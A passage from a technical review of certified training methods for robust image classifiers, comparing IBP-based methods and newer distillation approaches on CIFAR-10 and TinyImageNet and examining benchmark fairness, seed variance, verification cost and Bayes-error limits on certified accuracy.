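| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
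| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

On average, AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 3.5 points higher than CC-Dist's, and its standard accuracy was 1.7 points lower. The size of the certified advantage is doubtful, because CC-Dist did much worse in this comparison than in De Palma's own experiments. Its certified accuracy was 59.80% instead of 64.60% at 2/255, and 23.57% instead of 27.88% on TinyImageNet. Compared with De Palma's figures, AD-CERT leads by only 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively.

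The teacher is the most likely cause of the difference. Melis and colleagues point out that they matched De Palma's interval weight and main regularization setting, and they acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist and its teacher could narrow the difference. De Palma trained several teachers and kept the one that produced the best student, whereas at 2/255 Melis and colleagues used a ready-made teacher from CTBENCH. Their CC-Dist network was nearly as resistant to attacks as De Palma's (69.97% against 70.71%), but its verification gap was 10 points instead of 6. The rerun therefore lost mainly verifiability, which a different teacher or a larger α might restore.

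Melis and colleagues tested AD-CERT and CC-Dist with four teachers, but only on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the gap between the two methods was already smallest. AD-CERT led with every teacher, with certified accuracy between 35.21% and 35.84%, compared with 33.75% to 34.81% for CC-Dist. It also varied less between training runs, averaging 35.78% with a spread of 0.15 points over three runs at this radius, against 34.68% and 0.32 points for CC-Dist. AD-CERT's advantage at 8/255 therefore looks real but small. Nobody has tested whether its advantage at the smaller radii holds with a different teacher.

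De Palma had also tried matching the teacher's outputs instead of its features and found the opposite ranking. At 2/255, the output version reached 63.65% certified accuracy, about a point below CC-Dist, and its standard accuracy was also lower. But that version compared the teacher's outputs with a mixture of the student's attacked outputs and its IBP bounds, while AD-CERT uses the attacked outputs alone. The two results are compatible if output matching works best when the comparison with the teacher leaves out the IBP bounds.

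## How much of the reported progress survives a fair comparison?

When Melis and colleagues tested CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, its certified accuracy was almost five percentage points lower than in De Palma's experiments with the same architecture. Such discrepancies usually go unnoticed because researchers often copy scores from earlier papers. As Mao and colleagues point out, they do this because retraining and verifying older methods takes so much computation. The copied scores were obtained with different verifiers, time limits, training schedules and amounts of tuning, so a higher score in a newer paper can result from any of these as well as from a better method.

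Verification conditions alone have changed several times. De Palma and colleagues gave the verifier OVAL 1,800 seconds per image in 2023, Mao and colleagues gave MN-BaB 1,000 seconds in 2025, and De Palma gave OVAL 600 seconds in 2026. The same time limit also allows more computation on a faster GPU, and De Palma's experiments ran on six GPU models several generations apart.

Copying can introduce errors too. De Palma's table of earlier results lists the CROWN-IBP network from CTBENCH with a certified accuracy of 53.97% at 2/255. That score belongs to an older network, and the CTBENCH network's correct score is 57.11%.

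### One codebase for every method

Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They implemented six certified training methods in one codebase, used each to train a CNN-7 network, and verified all the networks with the same program and time limit.

CTBENCH also corrects two faults in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which relies on the mean and variance of the current batch. When a batch was too large for the GPU's memory, earlier code split it and computed these statistics from the pieces. It also used one set of statistics for the attack and another for the loss on unmodified images, so the two parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks. CTBENCH computes the statistics once per batch and uses them throughout.

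For each method and radius, Mao and colleagues then searched a grid of training settings. Even minor settings affected certified accuracy. A very weak penalty on large weights raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.45% to 55.99%, and a penalty five times as strong lowered it to 54.11%.

The table compares the published certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with the retuned ones.

| Method | 2/255: published | Retuned | 8/255: published | Retuned |
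|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% | 55.99% | 34.97% | 35.28% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 57.11% | 33.38% | 32.59% |
| SABR | 62.84% | 63.61% | 35.13% | 35.34% |
| TAPS | 61.56% | 61.27% | 35.10% | 35.25% |
| STAPS | 62.98% | 64.21% | 34.65% | 35.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% | 64.41% | 35.44% | 35.41% |

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP shrinks from 10.39 to 8.42 points at 2/255 and from 0.47 to 0.13 points at 8/255. At 2/255, both methods improve, IBP by 3.14 points and MTL-IBP by only 1.17.

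Much of IBP's gain probably comes from the verifier rather than from training. The published IBP score used an incomplete verifier, while the published MTL-IBP score already used a complete one. On the retuned IBP network, the complete verifier certifies 1.77 points more than interval bounds do, which may account for more than half of IBP's gain.

At 8/255, five of the six retuned methods are within 0.3 points of each other in certified accuracy. They differ more in standard accuracy, where MTL-IBP's lead over IBP grew from 4.41 to 5.77 points. On these figures, combining attacks with bounds mainly improves standard accuracy at the larger radius and leaves certified accuracy about the same.

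The effect of the corrected code is hard to separate from that of the tuning, because the correction makes more settings usable. Mao and colleagues give one example, IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%, the same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

A grid search can make a comparison unfair if it leaves out settings that suit one of the methods. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues set SABR's box to 40% of the ball's radius, and SABR's certified accuracy was 20.96%, almost seven points below MTL-IBP's 27.73%. With De Palma's box, only 0.4% of the radius, SABR matched MTL-IBP. Most of MTL-IBP's apparent lead on this dataset was probably due to the size of SABR's box.

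### How one network per method can mislead

Most methods have a setting that trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so each method can produce a range of networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing one network per method is therefore unreliable. Four of their own CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 illustrate the problem.

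| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP, A | 81.54% | 62.82% |
| MTL-IBP, B | 79.10% | 64.61% |
| SABR, C | 83.10% | 60.03% |
| SABR, D | 81.96% | 64.11% |

A paper comparing B with C would report that MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 4.6 points higher than SABR's, while a paper comparing A with D would report that SABR is better on both measures. Both papers would be using correct numbers from well-tuned networks.

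The alternative is to compare Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both standard and certified accuracy and better on at least one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that are not dominated by any of its others. All four networks in the table are on their own method's front. When the two fronts are combined, only A drops out, because D dominates it. MTL-IBP offers the highest certified accuracy and SABR the highest standard accuracy, so the choice depends on what the user needs.

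### Searching for whole fronts

Kaulen and colleagues looked for these fronts with a Bayesian search, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. They ran the search three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 trials per run, and merged the results. The search covered the learning rate, optimizer, length of each training phase, attack strength and each method's own parameters.

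Complete verification of 300 networks per method would have taken too long, so Kaulen and colleagues used incomplete verifiers to score networks during the search and ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only on a selection from the resulting front. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, the two kinds of verifier gave almost the same ranking of the selected networks (rank correlation 0.98). At 2/255 the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better MTL-IBP networks at that radius.

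The next table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy under four ways of comparing them. The last row uses the network with the highest certified accuracy on each front.

| Scores | Lead at 2/255 | Lead at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 10.39 points | 0.47 points |
| CTBENCH, main run | 8.42 points | 0.13 points |
| CTBENCH, average of three runs | 8.68 points | 0.24 points |
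| Kaulen and colleagues | 8.62 points | 0.39 points |

At 2/255, more than four-fifths of the original lead survives every comparison. At 8/255 there was hardly any lead to begin with.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods in their main comparison contribute to the combined front, including IBP from 2018. MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in standard accuracy, which CTBENCH had seemed to confirm, also shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.6 after the search. The published networks had standard accuracies of 53.35% for MTL-IBP and 48.94% for IBP. The search produced an MTL-IBP network with 54.18% standard and 35.27% certified accuracy, and an IBP network with 52.59% and 35.09%.

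IBP caught up partly because the search restored the loss on unmodified images, a part of the original recipe that later researchers had dropped. Newer methods had therefore been compared with a weakened version of IBP. Mao and colleagues capped the weight of that loss at 0.3 and settled on zero for IBP on CIFAR-10. In the three IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for 8/255, the weight starts between 0.70 and 0.96.

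At 8/255, the search limited SABR's box to half the ball's radius, although CTBENCH had used 70%, and SABR's highest certified accuracy occurred at that limit. A wider range might have given SABR a slightly better front, but it would probably not change the overall conclusion, since no network in either study exceeded 35.74% certified accuracy at this radius.

At small radii, Kaulen and colleagues found larger gains than earlier papers had reported, especially in standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's network D beats the published SABR network by 2.7 points in standard accuracy and 1.3 in certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy rose from 37.56% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 26.09% to 30.67%.

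Not all of these gains come from the newer losses. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2019, improved even more at 2/255, from a published certified accuracy of 53.97% to 60.94%. Kaulen and colleagues ran it without loss fusion, the shortcut that Mao and colleagues had used, and this network kept the tighter bounds until the end of training. MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP was 9.3 points in the original papers, 7.3 in CTBENCH and 3.7 after this search. CIFAR-10 networks at small radii have therefore improved more than the published record suggests, but less of the improvement comes from the newer losses. On TinyImageNet, where the two studies used the same variant of CROWN-IBP, MTL-IBP still leads it by about eight points.

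The new scores do not seem to depend on the code. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255 with the published settings, certified accuracy under incomplete verification was within about 1.3 points of the published values. They also kept the older batch normalization conventions and still slightly exceeded CTBENCH's best certified accuracy at this radius, so CTBENCH's corrections are unlikely to be essential.

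### Tuning on the test set

Machine-learning researchers normally train a network on a training set, compare settings on a validation set, and use a test set only once, at the end. In certified training, researchers commonly compare settings on the test set itself. De Palma acknowledges doing this and cites six earlier papers that did the same. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice clearly problematic but did it in their main experiments to keep their scores comparable.

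The practice inflates scores because the best result out of many is usually also a lucky one. Suppose 300 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 64%. On 10,000 test images, chance typically moves each score by about half a point. If the errors were independent, the best of the 300 would score about 65.4%. Real networks are tested on the same images and often fail on the same ones, so the actual inflation is smaller. It still grows with the number of settings tried, which favors the most heavily tuned methods.

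The results of Mao and colleagues show signs of such luck. They ran their main experiments with one fixed random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training images, and then repeated the training with three seeds. The main certified accuracy was higher than the three-seed average in nine of the twelve CIFAR-10 settings, and by an average of 0.23 points over all twelve. This difference is small, but it exceeds the whole published lead of SABR over IBP at 8/255.

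To measure the effect of test-set tuning, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches using a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, then verified the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts from test-set tuning dominated those from validation-set tuning for every method, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images.

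The evidence that scores were overestimated is convincing, but the size of the overestimate is less certain. Kaulen and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images and do not mention retraining the chosen networks on the full training set, so part of the difference may come from having less data. Test-set tuning also distorts absolute scores more than it distorts comparisons in which every method gets the same number of trials.

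### How much do scores vary between training runs?

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports that changing only the random seed used in training can greatly change a network's certified accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST, stopped each one when it reached a standard accuracy of 99.4%, and ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images. At a radius of 0.007, certified accuracy averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. On a second dataset, where the task was to detect frost in images of Mars, the standard deviation was as high as 11.8 points.

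Le and Cao compared these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement in any of the papers was 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that published improvements are likely to be unconvincing.

This conclusion does not apply to certified training, because Le and Cao used ordinary cross-entropy training, which does not make networks easier to verify. They also tested at radii where the verifier was close to its limit. Average certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.6% to 22.3% as the radius increased from 0.006 to 0.008, so a slight difference in how verifiable two networks are can produce very different scores. CTBENCH's smallest MNIST radius is 0.1, more than twelve times as large.

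The small number of test images adds noise. Le and Cao split their 100 images in half and checked whether the same seeds did well on both halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences between those networks were real. On the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311, and at most radii the standard deviation was five or six points, about what chance could produce with 100 images.

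Results vary far less between repeated runs of certified training than between runs of ordinary training, plausibly because ordinary training does not optimize for verifiability. Over De Palma's six runs of CC-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the 95% confidence interval for average certified accuracy was ±0.25 points. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 points, about a hundredth of Le and Cao's largest figure. In CTBENCH, the standard deviations on CIFAR-10 range from 0.09 to 0.68 points. Kaulen and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 0.5 points and treat only larger differences as significant.

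The table compares certified accuracies averaged over repeated runs. The MTL-IBP comparisons use the three runs by Mao and colleagues, and the CC-Dist comparisons use the six runs by De Palma.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Difference | Clearly beyond run-to-run variation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP over IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.68 points | yes |
| MTL-IBP over IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7.62 points | yes |
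| MTL-IBP over IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.24 points | no |
| MTL-IBP over SABR | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.38 points | no |
| CC-Dist over CC-IBP | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.92 points | yes |
| CC-Dist over CC-IBP | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.16 points | yes |
| CC-Dist over CC-IBP | ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.56 points | yes |
| CC-Dist over CC-IBP | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.16 points | no |

The large gain from pure interval training to the combined methods at small radii is well established, and so is the smaller gain from adding a teacher. The ranking among the combined methods is much less certain. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published scores of SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP differ by at most 0.4 points. According to Mao and colleagues, published scores are usually the best of three runs. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs, the best of three is on average about 0.25 points above the mean, roughly the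 published difference between STAPS and MTL-IBP.

These intervals cover only the randomness of training. Tuning can have a much larger effect, as SABR's results on TinyImageNet show.

### The cost of verification

Researchers rarely repeat runs or verify whole fronts because of the GPU time involved. Mao and colleagues trained their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 in about 10 hours on one GPU, but verifying it took about 75 hours. Kaulen and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 to verify MTL-IBP networks at this radius, or about five and a half days for all 10,000 test images.

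Kaulen and colleagues used about 5,500 GPU-hours to verify the CIFAR-10 fronts of their four main methods at both radii, compared with 2,100 for the searches that found them. Networks for 2/255 took 70% of the verification time because incomplete verifiers leave many more images undecided for these networks. On TinyImageNet, the searches took about 5,400 hours and verification took 1,700.

Kaulen and colleagues also tested shorter time limits. On CIFAR-10, reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the Pareto fronts largely unchanged. At 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are reductions by factors of about six and seven, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved verification time.

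Longer verification time limits raise certified accuracy somewhat, but they mostly shift the whole front without changing which networks are on it. The different limits in earlier papers have therefore probably distorted absolute scores more than the ranking of methods. Reducing the number of tuning trials did more harm. For SABR on TinyImageNet, the area under the front grew by another 7% between the 50th and the 75th trial of each run. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend shortening verification before reducing tuning when GPU time is fixed.

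## Is the gap on CIFAR-10 closing?

The gap is closing at a radius of 2/255, though much more slowly since 2020, and has hardly moved at 8/255 since 2021. How fast it seems to close depends on which results one compares, so the two tables below mark each figure as original or retuned. Original figures come from the researchers who introduced the method or version, and retuned figures come from later researchers who trained an existing method with better settings.

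### Eight years of results

The first table covers radius 2/255.

| Date | Method | Standard | Certified | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | – | 50.02% | Gowal and colleagues | original |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | Zhang and colleagues | original |
| 2020 | COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | Balunović and Vechev | original |
| 2021 | IBP with repairs | 66.84% | 52.85% | Shi and colleagues | original |
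| 2022 | SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | Müller and colleagues | original |
| 2023 | CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | De Palma and colleagues | original |
| 2025 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| 2025 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| February 2026 | CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | De Palma | original |
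| 2026 | MTL-IBP | 79.10% | 64.61% | Kaulen and colleagues | retuned |
| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues | original |

The second covers 8/255.

| Date | Method | Standard | Certified | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | – | 32.04% | Gowal and colleagues | original |
| 2019 | CROWN-IBP | 45.98% | 33.06% | Zhang and colleagues | original |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 46.29% | 33.38% | Xu and colleagues | original |
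| 2021 | IBP with repairs | 48.94% | 34.97% | Shi and colleagues | original |
| 2022 | SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | Müller and colleagues | original |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% | 35.44% | De Palma and colleagues | original |
| 2025 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| 2025 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | Mao and colleagues | retuned |
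| February 2026 | CC-Dist | 55.13% | 35.52% | De Palma | original |
| 2026 | IBP | 52.59% | 35.09% | Kaulen and colleagues | retuned |
| June 2026 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues | original |

All these networks use ReLUs, so the second table doesn't cover the whole field. SortNet, a specialized architecture, reached 40.39% at 8/255 in 2022.

The last digits in the tables mean little. Melis and colleagues report AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 as 65.08% in one comparison and 65.20% in another, with a standard accuracy of 79.21% in both. The difference is twelve of the 10,000 test images. If both results come from verifying the same network, different hardware could explain it.

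A network outside the series, the narrower of the two CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification contest, had a higher certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255. This shows that 65.08% is not the limit. The contest compares verifiers, not training methods, so the score does not show which method is best.

### How the starting year changes the verdict

The next table lists the highest certified accuracy published by the end of each year and the average gain per calendar year from there to AD-CERT.

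| Starting year | Best at 2/255 | Gain per year | Best at 8/255 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 50.02% | 1.88 points | 32.04% | 0.48 points |
| 2020 | 60.5% | 0.76 | 33.38% | 0.41 |
| 2021 | 60.5% | 0.92 | 34.97% | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 62.84% | 0.56 | 35.13% | 0.18 |
| 2023 | 63.78% | 0.43 | 35.44% | 0.13 |
| 2025 | 64.41% | 0.67 | 35.44% | 0.40 |

Certified accuracy at 2/255 has risen by almost two points a year since 2018, but by less than a third of that rate since 2022. The rate since 2018 is higher because 10.5 of the 15.1 points gained at this radius came by 2020, most of them with COLT.

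Starting from a network that was not the best of its time can also exaggerate progress. In 2021, Shi and colleagues published an IBP network with a certified accuracy of 52.85% at 2/255, but COLT had reached 60.5% a year earlier. Shi and colleagues were mainly trying to shorten training. Measured from their network, the gain is 2.45 points a year, the fastest rate of all.

A single year is too short to support the apparent speed-up in the last row. At 2/255, the increase from 64.41% to 65.08% is the difference between one tuned network and another. Mao and colleagues found that three runs of MTL-IBP with different random seeds averaged 64.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Melis and colleagues repeated their training runs only at 8/255. De Palma's comparison over six runs, in which adding a teacher raised certified accuracy by 0.92 points, is better evidence of recent progress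 at 2/255.

At 8/255 the small rise since 2021 is probably real. AD-CERT averaged 35.78% and retuned IBP 34.99% over three runs each, and the 0.79-point difference is several times what chance variation between runs would produce. The gain is still small for five years of work, and part of it may come from selection. Melis and colleagues chose the teacher for this radius after comparing four on the test images. With the teacher that gave the lowest result, AD-CERT reached 35.21%, slightly below retuned IBP's best network.

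"Plateau" is therefore a fair description of ReLU networks at 8/255, but it is too strong at 2/255, where gains since 2022 total 2.24 points and at least some hold up across repeated runs. Since 2018, the gap between certified accuracy and the 91.27% standard accuracy of an ordinarily trained CNN-7 has shrunk from 41.3 to 26.2 points at 2/255, but only from 59.2 to 55.4 points at 8/255.

### Better methods or better execution?

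At 2/255, the best original figure rose by 15.06 points between 2018 and 2026. Over the same period, the figure for IBP, the oldest method, rose from 50.02% to 55.99% with retuning, a gain of 5.97 points. As a rough estimate, 40% of the total rise therefore came from training IBP better, with a different network, better initialization, fuller normalization and more careful tuning. The other 60% came from newer methods.

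At 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 32.04% to 35.28%, which is 3.24 of the 3.80 points gained in total. Better execution of this 2018 idea accounts for roughly 85% of the progress. This estimate is crude because the 2018 network also used an adversarial loss, which the retuned network lacks. Without that loss, the 2018 result would have been lower and IBP's share of the progress larger.

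### Where the remaining points are lost

The distance from a certified network to an ordinarily trained CNN-7 has three parts:

91.27% − certified = (91.27% − standard) + (standard − attack-tested) + (attack-tested − certified)

The first part is the standard accuracy lost in training. The second is the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes them. The third is the verification gap. The table gives all three in percentage points for AD-CERT and two of the networks that Mao and colleagues trained.

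| Radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Lost to attacks | Verification gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 23.78 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 35.28 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 12.45 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 26.86 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 12.06 | 10.82 | 3.31 | 26.19 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.76 | 13.03 | 0.20 | 55.99 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 36.99 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 55.86 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 37.58 | 17.00 | 0.85 | 55.43 |

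Better verifiers alone can close very little of the gap. If a perfect verifier proved AD-CERT robust in every unresolved case, certified accuracy would rise to 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255. That would close 13% of the gap at 2/255 and 1.5% at 8/255. CC-Dist would gain slightly more because its verification gap is larger (6.11 points at 2/255 and 1.28 at 8/255).

At 2/255, nearly all the progress from IBP to AD-CERT came from halving the loss in standard accuracy. The share lost to attacks barely changed, and the verification gap grew by about three points. At 8/255, AD-CERT's standard accuracy is 5.18 points higher than IBP's, but it loses 3.97 more points to attacks and 0.65 more to the verifier. Out of 10,000 test images, it classifies 518 more correctly but certifies only 56 more, mainly because a small change to the image can overturn most of the extra correct answers.

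The parts therefore cannot be treated as separate problems. A method that raises standard accuracy at 8/255 without making the newly correct images robust only moves points from the first column to the second.

### The distance to adversarially trained networks

Ordinary training is a demanding standard because an ordinary network isn't trained to be robust. Comparison with an adversarially trained CNN-7 separates the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to making that robustness provable. The table includes EDAC, a refinement of PGD training, and a version of AD-CERT that trains the student without the interval term, leaving only distillation on attacked images. Attack-tested accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

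| Radius | Training | Standard | Attack-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| 2/255 | Distillation without intervals | 88.64% | 73.62% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% |
| 8/255 | PGD, 240 epochs | 78.71% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | PGD, 30 epochs | 76.14% | 42.55% |
| 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% |

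EDAC loses about 2 points of standard accuracy at 2/255 and 12 at 8/255. AD-CERT loses roughly another 10 points at 2/255 and 25 at 8/255. Most of the loss at both radii therefore comes from making robustness provable rather than from making the network resist attacks.

At 8/255, certified training appears to have caught up with PGD training only when the reference is the weaker of the two PGD networks. AD-CERT has slightly higher attack-tested accuracy than that network, which was trained for 240 epochs. Melis and colleagues also trained a PGD network on De Palma's short schedule of 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Its attack-tested accuracy was almost seven points higher than the 240-epoch network's, and clearly higher than AD-CERT's.

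A much stronger verifier could also help indirectly, by letting researchers use less interval training, or even none. If it could then certify every image that survives AutoAttack, the best networks in the table would have certified accuracies of 73.62% at 2/255 and 42.55% at 8/255. These are 8.5 and 6.7 points above AD-CERT, and the networks would also have far better standard accuracy. This would be a large advance by the field's standards, but certified accuracy would still be 18 and 49 points below the standard accuracy of ordinary training. Closing that remaining gap would require more robust networks, however strong the verifier.

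### Standard accuracy has its own trend

The record for certified accuracy understates progress in some cases and overstates it in others. At 2/255, AD-CERT has nearly the same standard accuracy as the 2022 SABR network (79.21% against 79.24%) and certifies 2.24 points more. CC-Dist improves on SABR by 2.31 points in standard accuracy and 1.76 points in certified accuracy. For anyone who cares about both measures, CC-Dist is the bigger advance, although it does not hold the record.

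At 8/255, the highest certified accuracy has barely risen since 2021, but networks now reach it with higher standard accuracy. From the IBP network of 2021 to CC-Dist, certified accuracy rose by 0.55 points and standard accuracy by 6.19. Certified accuracy has also improved among networks with similar standard accuracy. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues trained a CROWN-IBP network with a standard accuracy of 54.53% and a certified accuracy of 30.45%. The retuned MTL-IBP network of 2025 has a standard accuracy of 54.28% and a certified accuracy of 35.41%.

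It is less clear how much the newer losses contributed to this. At the larger radius, AD-CERT beats the tuned IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues by only 1.10 points in standard accuracy and 0.75 in certified accuracy, and CC-Dist beats it by 2.54 and 0.43. By this comparison, eight years of new training losses have added between one and three points of standard accuracy and less than one point of certified accuracy.

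### Is 100% a possible target?

The comparison so far has been with ordinary training. But some images may be impossible to certify correctly because images of another class lie too close to them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) estimates that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. If that estimate is right, AD-CERT is within 2.41 points of the limit, which would explain the slowdown since 2022.

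Their argument starts from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a task:

Bayes error = average over images x of [ 1 − max over classes k of p(k | x) ]

where p(k | x) is the probability that an image which looks exactly like x belongs to class k. If a blurry picture is a cat in 70% of cases and a dog in 30%, even the best classifier will be wrong about it 30% of the time.

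Requiring robustness adds a further loss, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and class B from 10 to 20, the two are equally common, and the perturbation radius is 1. Each point's label is certain, so the Bayes error is zero. But a classifier that switches from A to B at 10 cannot be robust between 9 and 11, because the ball around each of those points contains points on both sides of the switch. Those points make up 10% of the data, and moving the switch does not help, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

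If class B instead ran from 12.5 to 22.5, a classifier that switches at 11.25 would be correct and robust on every point, and the ceiling would be 100%. A ceiling below 100% therefore exists only if the classes overlap or come within two radii of each other. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, that would require two images with different labels to differ by at most 4/255 in each of their 3,072 coordinates.

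To get a number for real data, Zhang and Sun estimate how the images of each class are distributed. They then blur each distribution by spreading every image evenly over its ball, and label each point with its most likely class. The formula counts every blurred point within reach of a boundary between these labels as lost, and adds the remaining uncertainty about the label at the other points. Because the calculation uses only the data and the radius, the result should apply to any classifier and any training method.

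The approach works well on Moons, a synthetic task with known distributions in which the points form two interlocking crescents. Zhang and Sun computed a ceiling of 85.72% for it, and a certifiably trained network reached 84.24%. But nobody knows the distributions for CIFAR-10, and there are several reasons to doubt the 67.49% figure.

One is the use of kernel density estimation, which estimates a distribution by placing a smooth bump on each known image and adding the bumps up. A few thousand points can cover a two-dimensional space well, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, so nearly all of the space is far from any known image. The width of the bumps therefore largely determines how much the classes overlap, and wide bumps can create an overlap that real photographs do not have.

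The formula also appears to count the perturbation twice. It requires a blurred point, which may already have moved by a full radius, to have another radius of room. In the example with class B starting at 12.5, the formula therefore counts about 0.6% of the data as lost, even though there is a classifier that is robust on every point. Researchers measure certified accuracy on balls around the original test images, so the formula is not a strict upper bound on it. The size of the error for CIFAR-10 is hard to estimate.

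Zhang and Sun anticipate the objection that the Bayes error hardly matters because real datasets are well separated. They answer that photography and compression destroy information, and that annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the images in a relabelled version of CIFAR-10. The disagreement is good evidence that some images are ambiguous, but it doesn't establish that images of different classes lie within 4/255 of each other. In any case, the benchmark scores each image against a single fixed label.

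Results from trained networks also cast some doubt on the bound. At 2/255, the attack-tested accuracies of PGD training, EDAC, distillation without intervals, CC-Dist and AD-CERT all exceed 67.49%, the highest by about six points. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so these results don't contradict the bound. But if the bound holds, AutoAttack must be missing adversarial examples on at least 6% of all test images for the network with the highest accuracy.

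Proving enough additional images robust would settle the question, and that may be within reach. The contest network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% left 658 of the 10,000 test images undecided. If more computing time proved 146 of them robust, its certified accuracy would pass 67.49%. The choice of test images moves such scores by about half a point, so a result just above 67.49% could still be luck. A convincing refutation would need to exceed that figure by a point or more.

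The six certified networks that Mao and colleagues compared give a different view of which images are out of reach.

| Radius | Certified for all six networks | For some | For none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 4,311 images | 3,339 | 2,350 |
| 8/255 | 2,268 images | 2,526 | 5,206 |

Together, the six networks certify 76.5% of the images at 2/255 and 47.9% at 8/255, counting every image that at least one network certifies. No single network has come close to either figure, and both are somewhat inflated because six networks have six chances to get a difficult image right by luck. Still, an image that one network certifies is not impossible to certify. The images that all six fail on make up about 60% of an average network's failures at 2/255 and about 80% at 8/255. Some of these images may be ambiguous, but, as on MNIST, a shared weakness of interval bounds could also explain why all six networks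 fail on them.

A follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), extends the argument to a weaker guarantee, under which the prediction only has to hold for most of the ball. It derives a limit from the Bayes error for full robustness in a much smaller ball, but does not test the original estimate for CIFAR-10.

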